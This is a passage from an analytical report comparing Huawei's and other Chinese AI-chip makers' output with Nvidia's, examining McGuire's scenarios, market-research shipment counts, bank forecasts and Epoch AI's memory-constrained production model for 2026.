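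He assumed that Nvidia would make 4.5 million chips in 2025, the middle of a range its chief executive had given, and that production would grow 50 percent a year after that. He also assumed that Nvidia would release a new chip every year, and that each would make up 20 percent of production in its first year and 80 percent in its second. In the high scenario, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

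The next table reproduces that result, in millions. Huawei's computing power is calculated by treating a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51. Nvidia's is calculated backward from McGuire's percentages.

| Year | Huawei chips | Huawei H100-equivalents | Nvidia chips | Nvidia H100-equivalents | H100s per Nvidia chip | Huawei as share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4.5 | 12 | 2.7 | 5.3% |
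| 2026 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 6.75 | 33 | 4.9 | 4% |
| 2027 | 4.0 | 2.04 | 10.1 | about 130 | about 13 | 1.6% |

The Wire China reports McGuire's 2025 result as 5.3 percent, which implies about 12 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia. McGuire says three million H200s would be about 9 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, and 4.5 million would be about 3 percent of its 2027 output. An H200 counts as one H100, so the 2026 total is about 33 million. For 2027, a total of about 130 million is consistent, after rounding, with both the 3 percent for H200s and the 2 percent for Huawei. In the median scenario, Huawei's shares are half those in the table, which matches McGuire's "under 3 percent" in 2025 and 1 percent in 2027.

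Huawei's share falls even though its production grows faster than Nvidia's. It makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 2.25 times as many. Measured in chips alone, Huawei would go from 18 percent of Nvidia's output to 40 percent. Changing one assumption at a time shows what reverses the trend:

| Change to the high scenario | Huawei as share of Nvidia, 2027 |
|---|---|
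| None | 1.6% |
| Huawei's chips stay as fast as the 910C | 2.5% |
| Huawei makes only 960s | 3.1% |
| Nvidia's output stays at 4.5 million chips | 3.5% |
| Nvidia's chips stay as fast as in 2025 | 7.5% |

Only the last change makes Huawei's share rise, so the fall depends mainly on Nvidia's chips getting almost five times faster in two years. It depends much less on how many chips either company makes or on the 950 being slower than the 910C.

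That speed-up is also one of the more debatable numbers in the paper. McGuire measures chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format it uses. He says this leaves out the benefit of short formats such as FP4, and for most chips it does, because halving the bits doubles the speed. But Nvidia's B300 is three times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, so its score is 50% higher at FP4. McGuire's claim that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's seems to rely on that higher score, since at FP8 the B300 scores only 2.9 times as high as Huawei's 910C.

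The choice of number format affects the estimates considerably. McGuire's percentages imply that the average Nvidia chip of 2025 equalled 2.7 H100s, while Epoch AI's method, which compares chips at FP8, gives about 2.0. In ChinaTalk three months earlier, McGuire had said that Nvidia's best chip in late 2027 would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. In the paper he says 17 times. Both figures are based on the same roadmaps, yet the second is about a third lower, so the ratio is not very precise.

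Still, the downward trend would hold even if Nvidia's average chip equalled far fewer than 13 H100s. If Huawei made four million 950s in 2027 and Nvidia made 10.1 million chips, Huawei would keep its 5.3 percent only if Nvidia's average chip equalled 3.8 H100s. Epoch AI expects the average to reach 3.9 in 2026, so Nvidia's chips would have to stop improving for a year for that to happen.

Huawei has a better chance of holding its share if it can switch to the Ascend 960, which it now plans to launch in early 2027, sooner than McGuire assumed. Four million 960s would keep its share at 5.3 percent until Nvidia's average chip had the computing power of 7.5 H100s, but Huawei would have to find enough memory to make that many.

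### The paper's use of its sources

McGuire significantly misstated SemiAnalysis's forecast. He wrote that it expected Huawei to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025 because of the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026, the year they expected Huawei to depend on CXMT's memory.

He also wrote that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025, but SemiAnalysis's figure was nearly 1.5 million chips, which would take about 2.5 million dies.

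Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's AI chip capabilities still pale in comparison to American silicon* repeated the first mistake, crediting SemiAnalysis with the 200,000 to 300,000 figure for 2025. A reader who saw that figure beside the Commerce Department's 200,000 would have thought that two independent estimates agreed, but SemiAnalysis had published its number partly to dispute the Commerce Department's.

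In ChinaTalk, too, McGuire seems to have seen agreement where there was none. He said Bloomberg's report of 300,000 chips for 2025 "validates" the official 200,000, but Bloomberg's figure covered only the 910C, not the whole Ascend line.

As a result, the scenario McGuire labelled high for 2025 was the central estimate, and the one he labelled median was about half of what Huawei made. He called the high scenario's 800,000 chips "double the highest public estimates", but SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier, and the Wall Street Journal's sources had given a similar one in April.

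His assumptions about Nvidia were also less cautious than he thought. He called growth of 50 percent a year conservative because Nvidia's chief executive had said that production doubled in 2025. Epoch AI estimates unit sales growth of only 17 percent that year and about 31 percent in 2026.

### Whether the conclusion survives

The next table compares McGuire's high scenario with later estimates, mostly Epoch AI's. Quantities are in millions.

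| | McGuire, 2025 | Later estimate, 2025 | McGuire, 2026 | Later estimate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Huawei H100-equivalents | 0.64 | 0.53 | 1.31 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.75 | 5.9 |
| Nvidia H100-equivalents | 12 | 8.9 | 33 | 23 |
| Huawei as share of Nvidia | 5.3% | 5.9% | 4% | 3.8% |

The percentages match closely partly by luck, because McGuire's high scenario overstates Huawei's computing power in 2026 by about half and Nvidia's by over 40 percent, and the two errors nearly cancel. The conclusion that Huawei's computing power is a small and falling share of Nvidia's still holds, even though his median scenario does not. Epoch AI says Huawei's share in 2026 would reach only 6 percent even at the extremes of its estimates.

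In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire also estimated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to equal Nvidia in 2027. At a 30 percent yield, with a quarter of packages failing, making them would take about 11 million wafers. SMIC's expected advanced capacity in 2026 is about 0.7 million wafers a year, so Huawei would fall far short even if his assumptions were badly wrong.

Opponents of chip sales have sometimes given lower figures for Huawei's output than the evidence supports. David Feith (2026), a former national security official, told the Senate banking committee in June that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. He used the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei would produce 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate, converted in roughly the same way by counting a 910C as a fifth of a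 B300, is about 220,000, or just over 3 percent of the 6.89 million that Feith gave for US production.

### Huawei and the Chinese market

Administration officials hoped that H200s would keep Chinese developers working with American technology instead of turning to Huawei, according to a longer extract of Bloomberg's story in Climateer Investing's *Trump’s Reprieve for Nvidia’s H200 Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). That argument depends on how much of China's demand Huawei can meet, not on whether it can rival Nvidia worldwide. A company with 5 percent of Nvidia's output could still dominate its home market if nobody else could sell there, and the habits and software developed around its chips might last.

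ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, raised a version of this objection with McGuire, asking whether total production was the right comparison when Nvidia supplies the whole world. McGuire called it a fair question. He thought Huawei might be able to support one serious AI company in China, but not a whole industry.

The evidence on demand mostly supports McGuire. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to Moolenaar's second letter. Those chips would provide over twice the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in all of 2026. Buyers may have ordered more than they needed in the hope of getting a share, but Huawei has said it can't keep up with demand in China. While that lasts, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so H200s would add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei. They might still persuade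 some developers to stay with Nvidia's software, a benefit that is harder to measure.

McGuire's estimate of the harm was also too high, because it was based on more exports than the eventual policy allowed. He assumed that Nvidia might export three million H200s to China in 2026, and he thought China could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029. The January rule capped H200 exports to China at half the number Nvidia had sold in the United States. Nvidia sold about 3.4 million H100s and H200s worldwide between January 2024 and October 2025. Even if all of them had been H200s sold to American customers, the cap would have allowed only 1.7 million.

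The Chinese government ended up limiting H200 sales more than the US government did. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, said China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). In January, Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country, The Star reported. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few shipments", according to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026).

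## Shipment counts by market research firms, and China's other chipmakers

Market research firms estimate the output of Huawei and its Chinese rivals by counting sales. The most detailed figures for 2025 come from IDC, an American research company. Reuters saw them and reported them in *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), carried by Khaleej Times. IDC estimated that about four million AI accelerator cards were shipped in China that year. Nvidia supplied 2.2 million (55 percent), Chinese makers 1.65 million (41 percent) and AMD 160,000.

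Huawei shipped 812,000 of those cards, about half of the Chinese total. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI reached almost the same number from models of dies and memory, and their agreement with IDC's sales-side figure is reassuring. But IDC published its figures seven months after SemiAnalysis's forecast, and its analysts may have used that forecast to fill gaps in their data.

IDC valued China's AI computing market at $19 billion in 2024, up 87 percent from the year before, and expected it to reach $25.9 billion in 2025, according to the journalist Gu. The market seems to have grown faster than that. In the first half of 2025, Chinese buyers spent $16 billion on AI servers containing over 1.9 million accelerators, according to *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market* (Ma, 2026). Nvidia had about 62 percent of the market in that half, and Chinese makers had about 35 percent. If those are shares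 of cards, Chinese shipments rose from about 670,000 in the first half to 980,000 in the second, while Nvidia's fell from 1.2 million to one million.

### What IDC counted

Firms like IDC usually ask chipmakers, server builders and distributors what they have sold, then check the answers against published revenue. Their counts probably leave out most smuggled chips, because smugglers don't report their sales.

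It is less clear whether IDC counted the chips Huawei kept for its own cloud business, which Bloomberg's sources put at about 100,000. IDC probably counted such chips for Alibaba, whose chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000 cards. Ma reports that Alibaba's own cloud has several clusters of 10,000 T-Head chips. If IDC left out the chips Huawei kept, Huawei's real total would be over 900,000.

The 2.2 million Nvidia cards are harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only 530,000 H20s between late January and late October 2025, and US rules barred it from selling China anything faster. Some H20s from 2024 may have reached customers in 2025, but probably not enough to account for the other 1.7 million cards. Most of those were probably weaker cards, including ones designed for gaming. Wallstreetcn's *Where are the opportunities for AI GPUs in China* (2025) reports that analysts at the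 bank Morgan Stanley found that Nvidia's consumer graphics cards do much of China's inference work.

Prices support this explanation. The $16 billion that buyers spent in the first half of 2025 comes to about $8,400 per accelerator, including the rest of the server. *China's AI Accelerators*, an April 2026 Morgan Stanley report by Chan, Yu and colleagues, gives a price of about $12,000 for an H20 alone. So the average accelerator must have been much cheaper than an H20.

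### The other Chinese makers

At least nine Chinese companies have now shipped more than 10,000 AI chips each, according to Ma. The next table combines IDC's 2025 counts with Chan and colleagues' estimates of chip speed. The counts for the smaller firms appear in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, which credits them to TrendForce. But the article's figures for the larger makers match IDC's exactly, so the two sets of figures almost certainly come from the same count.

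| Maker | Cards, 2025 | Typical chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Source of dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 910C | 0.8 | Mostly TSMC stockpile |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | Zhenwu PPU | 0.35 | Probably a Chinese foundry |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | P800 | 0.32 | Samsung and SMIC |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | MLU590 | 0.32 | Foreign foundry, moving to SMIC |
| Hygon | 83,000 | BW1000 | not given | not given |
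| MetaX | 66,000 | C500 | 0.24 | Now almost entirely SMIC |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 49,000 | BI-V100 | 0.13 | TSMC |
| Others | 133,000 | various | not given | various |

Chan and colleagues use the doubled "sparse" speeds for Nvidia's H100 and H200 but not for the Chinese chips. The table above uses ordinary speeds for both the Nvidia and the Chinese chips.

Huawei's Chinese rivals shipped slightly more cards than it did, but most of their chips are less than half as fast as a 910C. If Hygon's chips and those grouped under "others" are about as fast as the rest, the rivals' cards equal roughly 250,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 for Huawei. That would bring the Chinese total to about 780,000, or 5.6 percent of the world's new AI computing power in 2025.

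Nvidia therefore supplied less computing power in China than the Chinese makers did, at least through legal sales, even though it sold more cards. If its average card was as fast as an H20, its 2.2 million cards added up to 330,000 H100-equivalents. Even if they were twice as fast, they would total less than the Chinese makers' 780,000.

Company accounts can be used to check some of IDC's counts. Cambricon's revenue was 6.5 billion yuan in 2025, more than five times the year before, according to Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Giant Cambricon Posts First Annual Profit* (2026). Dividing that by IDC's count of 116,000 cards gives about 56,000 yuan per card. This falls between the prices Chan and colleagues give for Cambricon's MLU580 (50,000 yuan) and MLU590 (65,000 yuan), so IDC's count looks about right.

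The check works less well for two smaller firms. MetaX's revenue comes to about 25,000 yuan per card and Iluvatar's to about 21,000, while the chips in the table cost about 50,000 each. Both companies also make inference cards, which may be cheaper, but if they sold few of those, IDC's counts for them are about double the true numbers. Correcting that would lower the Chinese total of 1.65 million by only about 60,000 cards.

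In these counts, a "Chinese" chip is one designed by a Chinese company, but its dies are often made abroad. TSMC makes Iluvatar's chips to specifications that comply with US export rules. Wallstreetcn reports that Enflame, another Chinese designer, has also turned to TSMC for inference chips. Samsung made Kunlunxin's first chip in 2018 and remains a supplier. Most or all of Huawei's cards used TSMC dies, and when these are included, more than half of the 1.65 million cards may have had foreign-made compute dies. IDC's 41 percent is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories could supply on their own.

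### Competition for wafers and memory

Cambricon depends on the same SMIC production as Huawei. The United States blacklisted it in 2022, which cut it off from TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and it began moving its wafers to SMIC in 2025. Chan and colleagues assume that 45 percent of the dies for the MLU580 work, but only 25 percent of those for the MLU690, which Cambricon plans to ship in late 2026. They expect Cambricon's revenue to more than triple in 2026 but say SMIC's capacity and yields will still limit its sales.

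SMIC had few wafers to spare for Huawei's rivals in 2025. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that Morgan Stanley estimated SMIC was making 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month at the time, mainly for the Ascend, and would reach 18,000 a month at best by 2027. MetaX has partly avoided the competition for wafers by using an older SMIC process, which gives steadier yields but slower chips.

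New factories could ease the shortage. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that three plants dedicated to Huawei's chips would open by the end of 2026, and that China aimed to triple its total output of AI chips that year. Huawei denies planning a factory of its own, but Patel and colleagues believe it owns and runs such plants. They expect SMIC to have more wafers for Cambricon as these plants open. Cambricon's chips are popular with ByteDance, which provided 79 percent of its revenue in 2024.

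The other makers may also have used more memory than models of Huawei's output assume. The main chips from T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon each have 96 gigabytes of memory, or six stacks if each stack holds 16 gigabytes. The three firms' cards for 2025 would then need about three million stacks, but Epoch AI assigns only 2.6 million of the stockpiled stacks to all of Huawei's Chinese rivals.

The three firms may have used larger stacks or bought memory elsewhere, and not every Cambricon chip uses HBM. But if the firms drew more from the stockpile than Epoch AI assumes, less was left for Huawei. That would help explain why Huawei still has unused memory at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's accounts.

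### Forecasts for 2026

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, forecasts in *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) that Chinese makers will ship 2.123 million high-end data-centre accelerators in 2026, up 136 percent. It expects Huawei to take more than half of the Chinese market, but it expects Chinese makers to have only about 13 percent of the world market.

The growth rate implies that Chinese makers shipped about 900,000 such chips in 2025, far fewer than IDC's 1.65 million. DIGITIMES must be using a stricter definition of "high-end". Comparing IDC's count for 2025 with DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026 would therefore wrongly suggest that output is growing by only 29 percent.

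TrendForce publishes shares of China's market instead of chip counts, and has changed its forecast for 2026 twice. The December figures come from TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), the June figures from Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026), and the August figures from TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026).

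| Date of forecast | Chinese chip suppliers | Chinese internet firms' own chips | Foreign makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | about 50% | about 20% (the remainder) | nearly 30% |
| June 2026 | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| August 2026 | nearly 90% with internet firms' chips | included at left | about 10% |

The 50 percent forecast appears to leave out chips that companies such as Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves, while the 90 percent forecast includes them. With those chips included in both, the forecast Chinese share rose from a little over 70 percent, rather than 50, to nearly 90.

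TrendForce and IDC also disagree about 2025. Deng reports that TrendForce put the foreign share at 34 percent, which leaves 66 percent for Chinese chips. IDC put the Chinese share at 41 percent. Nvidia's weaker cards could explain most of the gap. If IDC had counted only H20s among Nvidia's cards, its Chinese share would be about 70 percent.

### Thirteen percent, half, or 3 percent

Figures for Chinese chips' share in 2026 can differ widely and still all be true. The same 2.123 million chips could make up 13 percent of the world's accelerators, half of China's spending on accelerators, and about 3 percent of the world's new computing power.

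DIGITIMES's 13 percent implies a world market of about 16.3 million accelerators. If each Chinese chip costs about $9,000, near the middle of Chan and colleagues' prices, the Chinese chips cost $19 billion in total. If Chinese companies spent another $19 billion on H200s at $30,000 each, they could buy about 630,000 of them.

Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei chip made in 2026 has, on average, about 0.59 times the computing power of an H100. The other Chinese makers' chips are slower, so 0.5 is a reasonable average for all of them together. At that average, the Chinese chips come to 1.06 million H100-equivalents, in a year when the world adds about 35 million.

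| Measure | Chinese chips | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.123 million | 16.3 million worldwide | 13% |
| Spending | $19 billion | $38 billion in China | 50% |
| H100-equivalents | 1.06 million | about 35 million worldwide | 3% |

The share of computing power is much lower than the share of chips because the world's average accelerator in this example equals 2.1 H100s, about four times the Chinese average. The share of spending is high because it counts only spending in China, where US rules and Chinese policy keep out most competitors.

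### How fewer imports raise the domestic share

Half of the spending in that example is on H200s, but few have reached China. Suppose only 70,000 arrive instead of 630,000, while Chinese makers' shipments stay the same.

| | 630,000 H200s | 70,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Chinese chips | $19 billion | $19 billion |
| Spending on H200s | $19 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Chinese share of spending | 50% | 90% |
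| Total H100-equivalents bought | 1.69 million | 1.13 million |

The Chinese share rises from 50 to 90 percent without any increase in production, and China gets a third less new computing power. If China supplies 90 percent of its own market, that might reflect a large increase in production, a shortage of chips, or some of each.

Forecasts for 2025 changed with US policy on the H20. In July of that year, *中国AI芯片大报告* (2025), from the investment research firm Bernstein, gave figures that imply about $16 billion of sales for Chinese makers in 2025. That would be 60 percent of the market if the US ban on the H20 had stayed, but 44 percent if H20 sales resumed. The same month, TrendForce raised its estimate of the foreign share to 49 percent because Washington had allowed H20 sales again.

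H20 sales did not recover as Bernstein had hoped. In December, Bernstein still put Nvidia's 2025 share at 54 percent, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), but TrendForce reported a later Bernstein estimate of about 40 percent. A forum post by gotodistance, in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, says Bernstein's later figures put the Chinese share at 58 percent, worth $16 billion. The post is a weak source, but its numbers fit Bernstein's July report closely, with Chinese sales unchanged at $16 billion and their share up from 44 to 58 percent.

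For 2026, Bernstein expects Nvidia's share to fall to 8 percent and Huawei's to reach about half, with AMD at around 12 percent. Chinese makers together would have about 80 percent of the market, according to KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. The forum post puts their supply at $19 billion, which implies a total market of about $24 billion, down from nearly $28 billion in 2025. If imports held steady instead of falling, the Chinese share would rise only from 58 to 62 percent.

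Bernstein probably underestimates growth in Chinese production. Huawei alone expected its AI chip revenue to rise by about $4.5 billion in 2026, more than the $3 billion increase in Bernstein's figures for all Chinese makers combined. Cambricon is also growing quickly.

In its August forecast, TrendForce expects Chinese makers' shipments of high-end chips to grow by more than 83 percent in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. If TrendForce's market shares are shares of chips, 66 of every 100 chips sold in 2025 were Chinese and 34 were foreign. With 83 percent growth and a 90 percent share, those numbers would become 121 Chinese chips and about 13 foreign ones in 2026. If foreign sales stayed at 34, the Chinese share would be 78 percent. So about half of the rise from 66 to 90 percent comes from higher Chinese output and half from fewer imports.

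On those figures, the whole market grows by about a third. In December, when TrendForce expected H200s to arrive, it forecast growth of over 60 percent. Its *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, published in June, also said the gap between demand and supply in China was widening.

### Bernstein's surplus in 2028

Bernstein expects Chinese companies' supply of AI chips to exceed domestic demand by 2028, according to Zuhair in *China's AI Chip Output Is Expected to Far Exceed Domestic Demand*. The yearly figures below come from gotodistance's post and the website Aigazine, neither of which gives demand for 2026.

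| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese supply | $16 billion | $19 billion | $39 billion | $91 billion |
| Chinese demand | $37 billion | not given | $69 billion | $88 billion |
| Supply as share of demand | 43% | not given | 57% | 103% |

The surplus depends on the last year of the forecast, when supply more than doubles while demand grows by 28 percent. In July 2025, Bernstein thought the market could move from a shortage to a surplus by 2027, but its later figures still show a shortage that year.

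At $10,000 each, $91 billion would buy about nine million chips, over four times DIGITIMES's forecast for 2026. Chinese foundries might be able to make enough compute dies for them. Morgan Stanley expects about 42,000 wafers a month in 2028, according to the website Index.vn, and yields that eventually reach about 50 percent. At that yield and 80 dies per wafer, the foundries would make around 20 million good dies a year, enough for nine million chips with two dies each.

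Memory is a bigger obstacle. If each chip used four HBM stacks, nine million chips would need 36 million stacks, and SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make only two million in 2026. Zuhair says Bernstein expects China to overcome all its supply constraints. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei relies only on Chinese-made HBM, its computing output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chips with cheaper memory, like the 950PR, could make up part of the difference.

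The surplus, if it arrives, would mean only that Chinese makers could fill the orders Chinese companies are likely to place, mostly for chips well behind Nvidia's. It could also reduce the market's dollar value, since Bernstein expects downward pressure on prices once supply catches up.

### Morgan Stanley's revisions

During 2025, Morgan Stanley cut its estimates of the value of China's AI chips by more than half, because it expected SMIC's yield on the 910B to be only 30 percent at the end of the year. In December it raised them. Zafar's article gives the amounts in millions of yuan, but Wallstreetcn's figures show that they should be in billions.

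| Forecast (billions of yuan) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 146 | 212 | 286.5 |
| After the cut | 58.5 | 94 | 136 |
| December 2025 | not given | 113 | 180 |

Morgan Stanley's lower forecast for 2025 was close to Huawei's reported AI chip revenue of $7.5 billion, or about 53 billion yuan. But Morgan Stanley based that forecast on a model of wafers from SMIC, and most of Huawei's dies that year came from TSMC, so the match is weak evidence that its assumptions about SMIC were right.

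The bank has also raised its forecasts of self-sufficiency, meaning Chinese makers' share of China's AI chip market. In December it expected 50 percent by 2027. Index.vn reports a forecast of 76 percent by 2030, up from 33 percent in 2024, and by April 2026 Chan and colleagues expected 86 percent by 2030. Both 2030 forecasts assume a total market of $67 billion, so the higher share adds about $7 billion to Chinese makers' forecast sales that year.

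Much of the evidence that made Chan and colleagues more optimistic was about demand and imports. They found that Nvidia's chips had become harder to get in China and that Chinese AI developers were willing to use local chips if the cost per token was competitive. Neither finding means that SMIC can make more dies. Their report recommends buying shares in Cambricon and Iluvatar and discloses that Morgan Stanley does or seeks to do business with companies it covers.

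Morgan Stanley is still much more cautious than Bernstein. Its 86 percent amounts to about $58 billion of Chinese chips in 2030, while Bernstein expects Chinese makers to be able to supply $91 billion in 2028.

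## Epoch AI's model of Huawei's output from 2026 to 2030

The most detailed public model of Huawei's production comes from Epoch AI's 2026 report on the company's chip roadmap. Epoch AI starts from memory, which it considers the tightest limit on production. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, matches each kind to the Ascend chip that can use it, and adds up the number of chips. Its total for 2026 includes memory from every source. It also projects output to 2028 using only HBM made in China. Those numbers are much lower and shouldn't be combined with the 2026 total into a single series.

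### The 2026 total

The table shows Epoch AI's chip counts. The last column gives their computing power, with a 910C counted as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
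| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and Nvidia's average chip is almost seven times as fast.

That share depends on how many Rubins Nvidia ships before the year ends. A Rubin runs at 35 petaflops in FP4. If it reaches half that speed in FP8, it equals almost nine H100s, and the 23 million figure implies about 1.3 million Rubins. If Nvidia ships only half of those and replaces the rest with Blackwells, its total drops to about 19 million and Huawei's share rises to 4.7 percent.

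The 910C row also depends on smuggling, although the chips in it contain stockpiled memory. Epoch AI adds 150,000 chips to the 280,000 910Cs that the remaining stockpile could supply, because it assumes that Huawei used smuggled memory in its 910Cs in 2025 and so saved an equal amount of stockpiled Samsung memory.

That assumption is a little odd, because Epoch AI takes the smuggled memory to be HBM3 or HBM3E, while the memory found in 910Cs was the older HBM2E. If the 910C can't use the newer kinds, Huawei would have kept them for the 950DT. They would be enough for about 200,000 950DTs, or 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI gets 120,000 H100-equivalents from the extra 910Cs, so the total would hardly change.

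### Smuggled memory

Epoch AI uses the published monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, which it describes as Samsung distributors, to estimate how much HBM is smuggled into China. Analysts suspect that sharp jumps in this revenue come from illegal HBM sales to China. Patel and colleagues pointed out that CoAsia's revenue rose sharply just after the US controls came into force. Epoch AI treats revenue above the usual level as payment for smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and allocates 80 percent of the memory to Huawei.

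If a fifth of packages fail, the chips that Epoch AI attributes to smuggling imply about $450 million of this extra revenue in 2025 and $180 million in 2026. The assumed HBM price may well be too low, since HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would buy a third as much memory. Huawei's total for 2026 would fall by about 150,000 chips, and its computing power would fall from 3.8 to 3.4 percent of Nvidia's.

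Looking at CoAsia's and Faraday's revenue can also miss smuggling that doesn't involve them. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues thought the route through the two companies had closed, because revenue had returned to normal. But Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, a SemiAnalysis report, say some Chinese companies still obtain HBM3. Some of it passes through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries. Intermediaries also ship partly assembled modules, which the rules don't treat as finished processors, and the buyers move the memory onto Chinese chips. Epoch AI calls its estimate highly speculative and asks readers to treat it as a scenario.

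### Smaller dies, two kinds of memory

The 950 is slower than the 910C, which is strange for a new flagship. This is probably because its smaller dies are easier for SMIC to make.

The next table shows how much the change could help. It uses the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, in which 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre dies work.

| | 910C die | 950 die |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
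| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 6 | 13 |

By this calculation, a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies, even though each 950 is only about two thirds as fast as a 910C. The real advantage may differ, because SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process that could produce more defects.

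The smaller dies also make Epoch AI's assumption that SMIC can keep up with the memory supply more plausible. With a fifth of packages failing, the 1.07 million 950s in its estimate need about 2.7 million good dies, or 53,000 wafers. The 430,000 910Cs need another 1.1 million dies. If about 400,000 of those come from the remaining TSMC stockpile, SMIC needs 48,000 wafers to make the other 700,000.

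Altogether SMIC would need to process about 8,400 wafers a month for Huawei, or 14% of the 60,000 a month of advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expected it to have in 2026. But Morgan Stanley estimated that SMIC was making only 7,000 AI-chip wafers a month in 2025, and Cambricon and other Chinese designers want some of them. SMIC could make enough for Epoch AI's total if it gives Huawei more wafers than it did in 2025.

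Huawei made two versions of the 950 because HBM was scarce. When Huawei began volume production of the 950PR in early 2026, CXMT could not make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was making a good deal of LPDDR. Using slower memory in the 950PR let Huawei save its HBM for the 950DT.

Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei has not disclosed how it makes the 950PR's memory. CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei that is neither ordinary LPDDR nor HBM. A single supplier with a single customer would have less reason to follow an industry standard.

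Ordinary memory also uses CXMT's factories much more efficiently. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. CXMT planned to start mass production of a faster generation, LPDDR6, in the second half of 2026, according to *CXMT Puts the Spotlight on 'Low-Power DRAM,' an HBM Alternative* (Kim, 2026). Nvidia also has an AI chip without HBM, the RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory. It has about the same FP4 speed and bandwidth as the 950PR, and Epoch AI suspects that American AI companies use it for prefill too.

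The 950DT comes with either 144 or 96 gigabytes of memory. Both versions have four HBM stacks and a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The smaller version probably uses stacks of eight memory dies, which are easier to make than the larger version's stacks of twelve. It can't be a 144-gigabyte chip with one dead stack, because that would have 108 gigabytes and only 3 terabytes per second. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 gigabytes. If they all had 144, the same memory supply would be enough for about 213,000 chips instead of 320,000.

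### Whether Chinese HBM arrived in time

Epoch AI expects 240,000 950DTs to contain Chinese HBM, but reported delays at CXMT cast some doubt on that forecast. CXMT had aimed to launch HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, it had not placed orders for mass production. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) had already reported in January that technical problems and requirements to use Chinese suppliers were delaying CXMT's HBM3.

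In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to make a steady supply of 8-high HBM3. They estimated that 35 percent of its memory dies passed testing on the wafer and 70 percent of those survived stacking and packaging, for a combined yield of about 25 percent. They thought CXMT might skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, the next generation.

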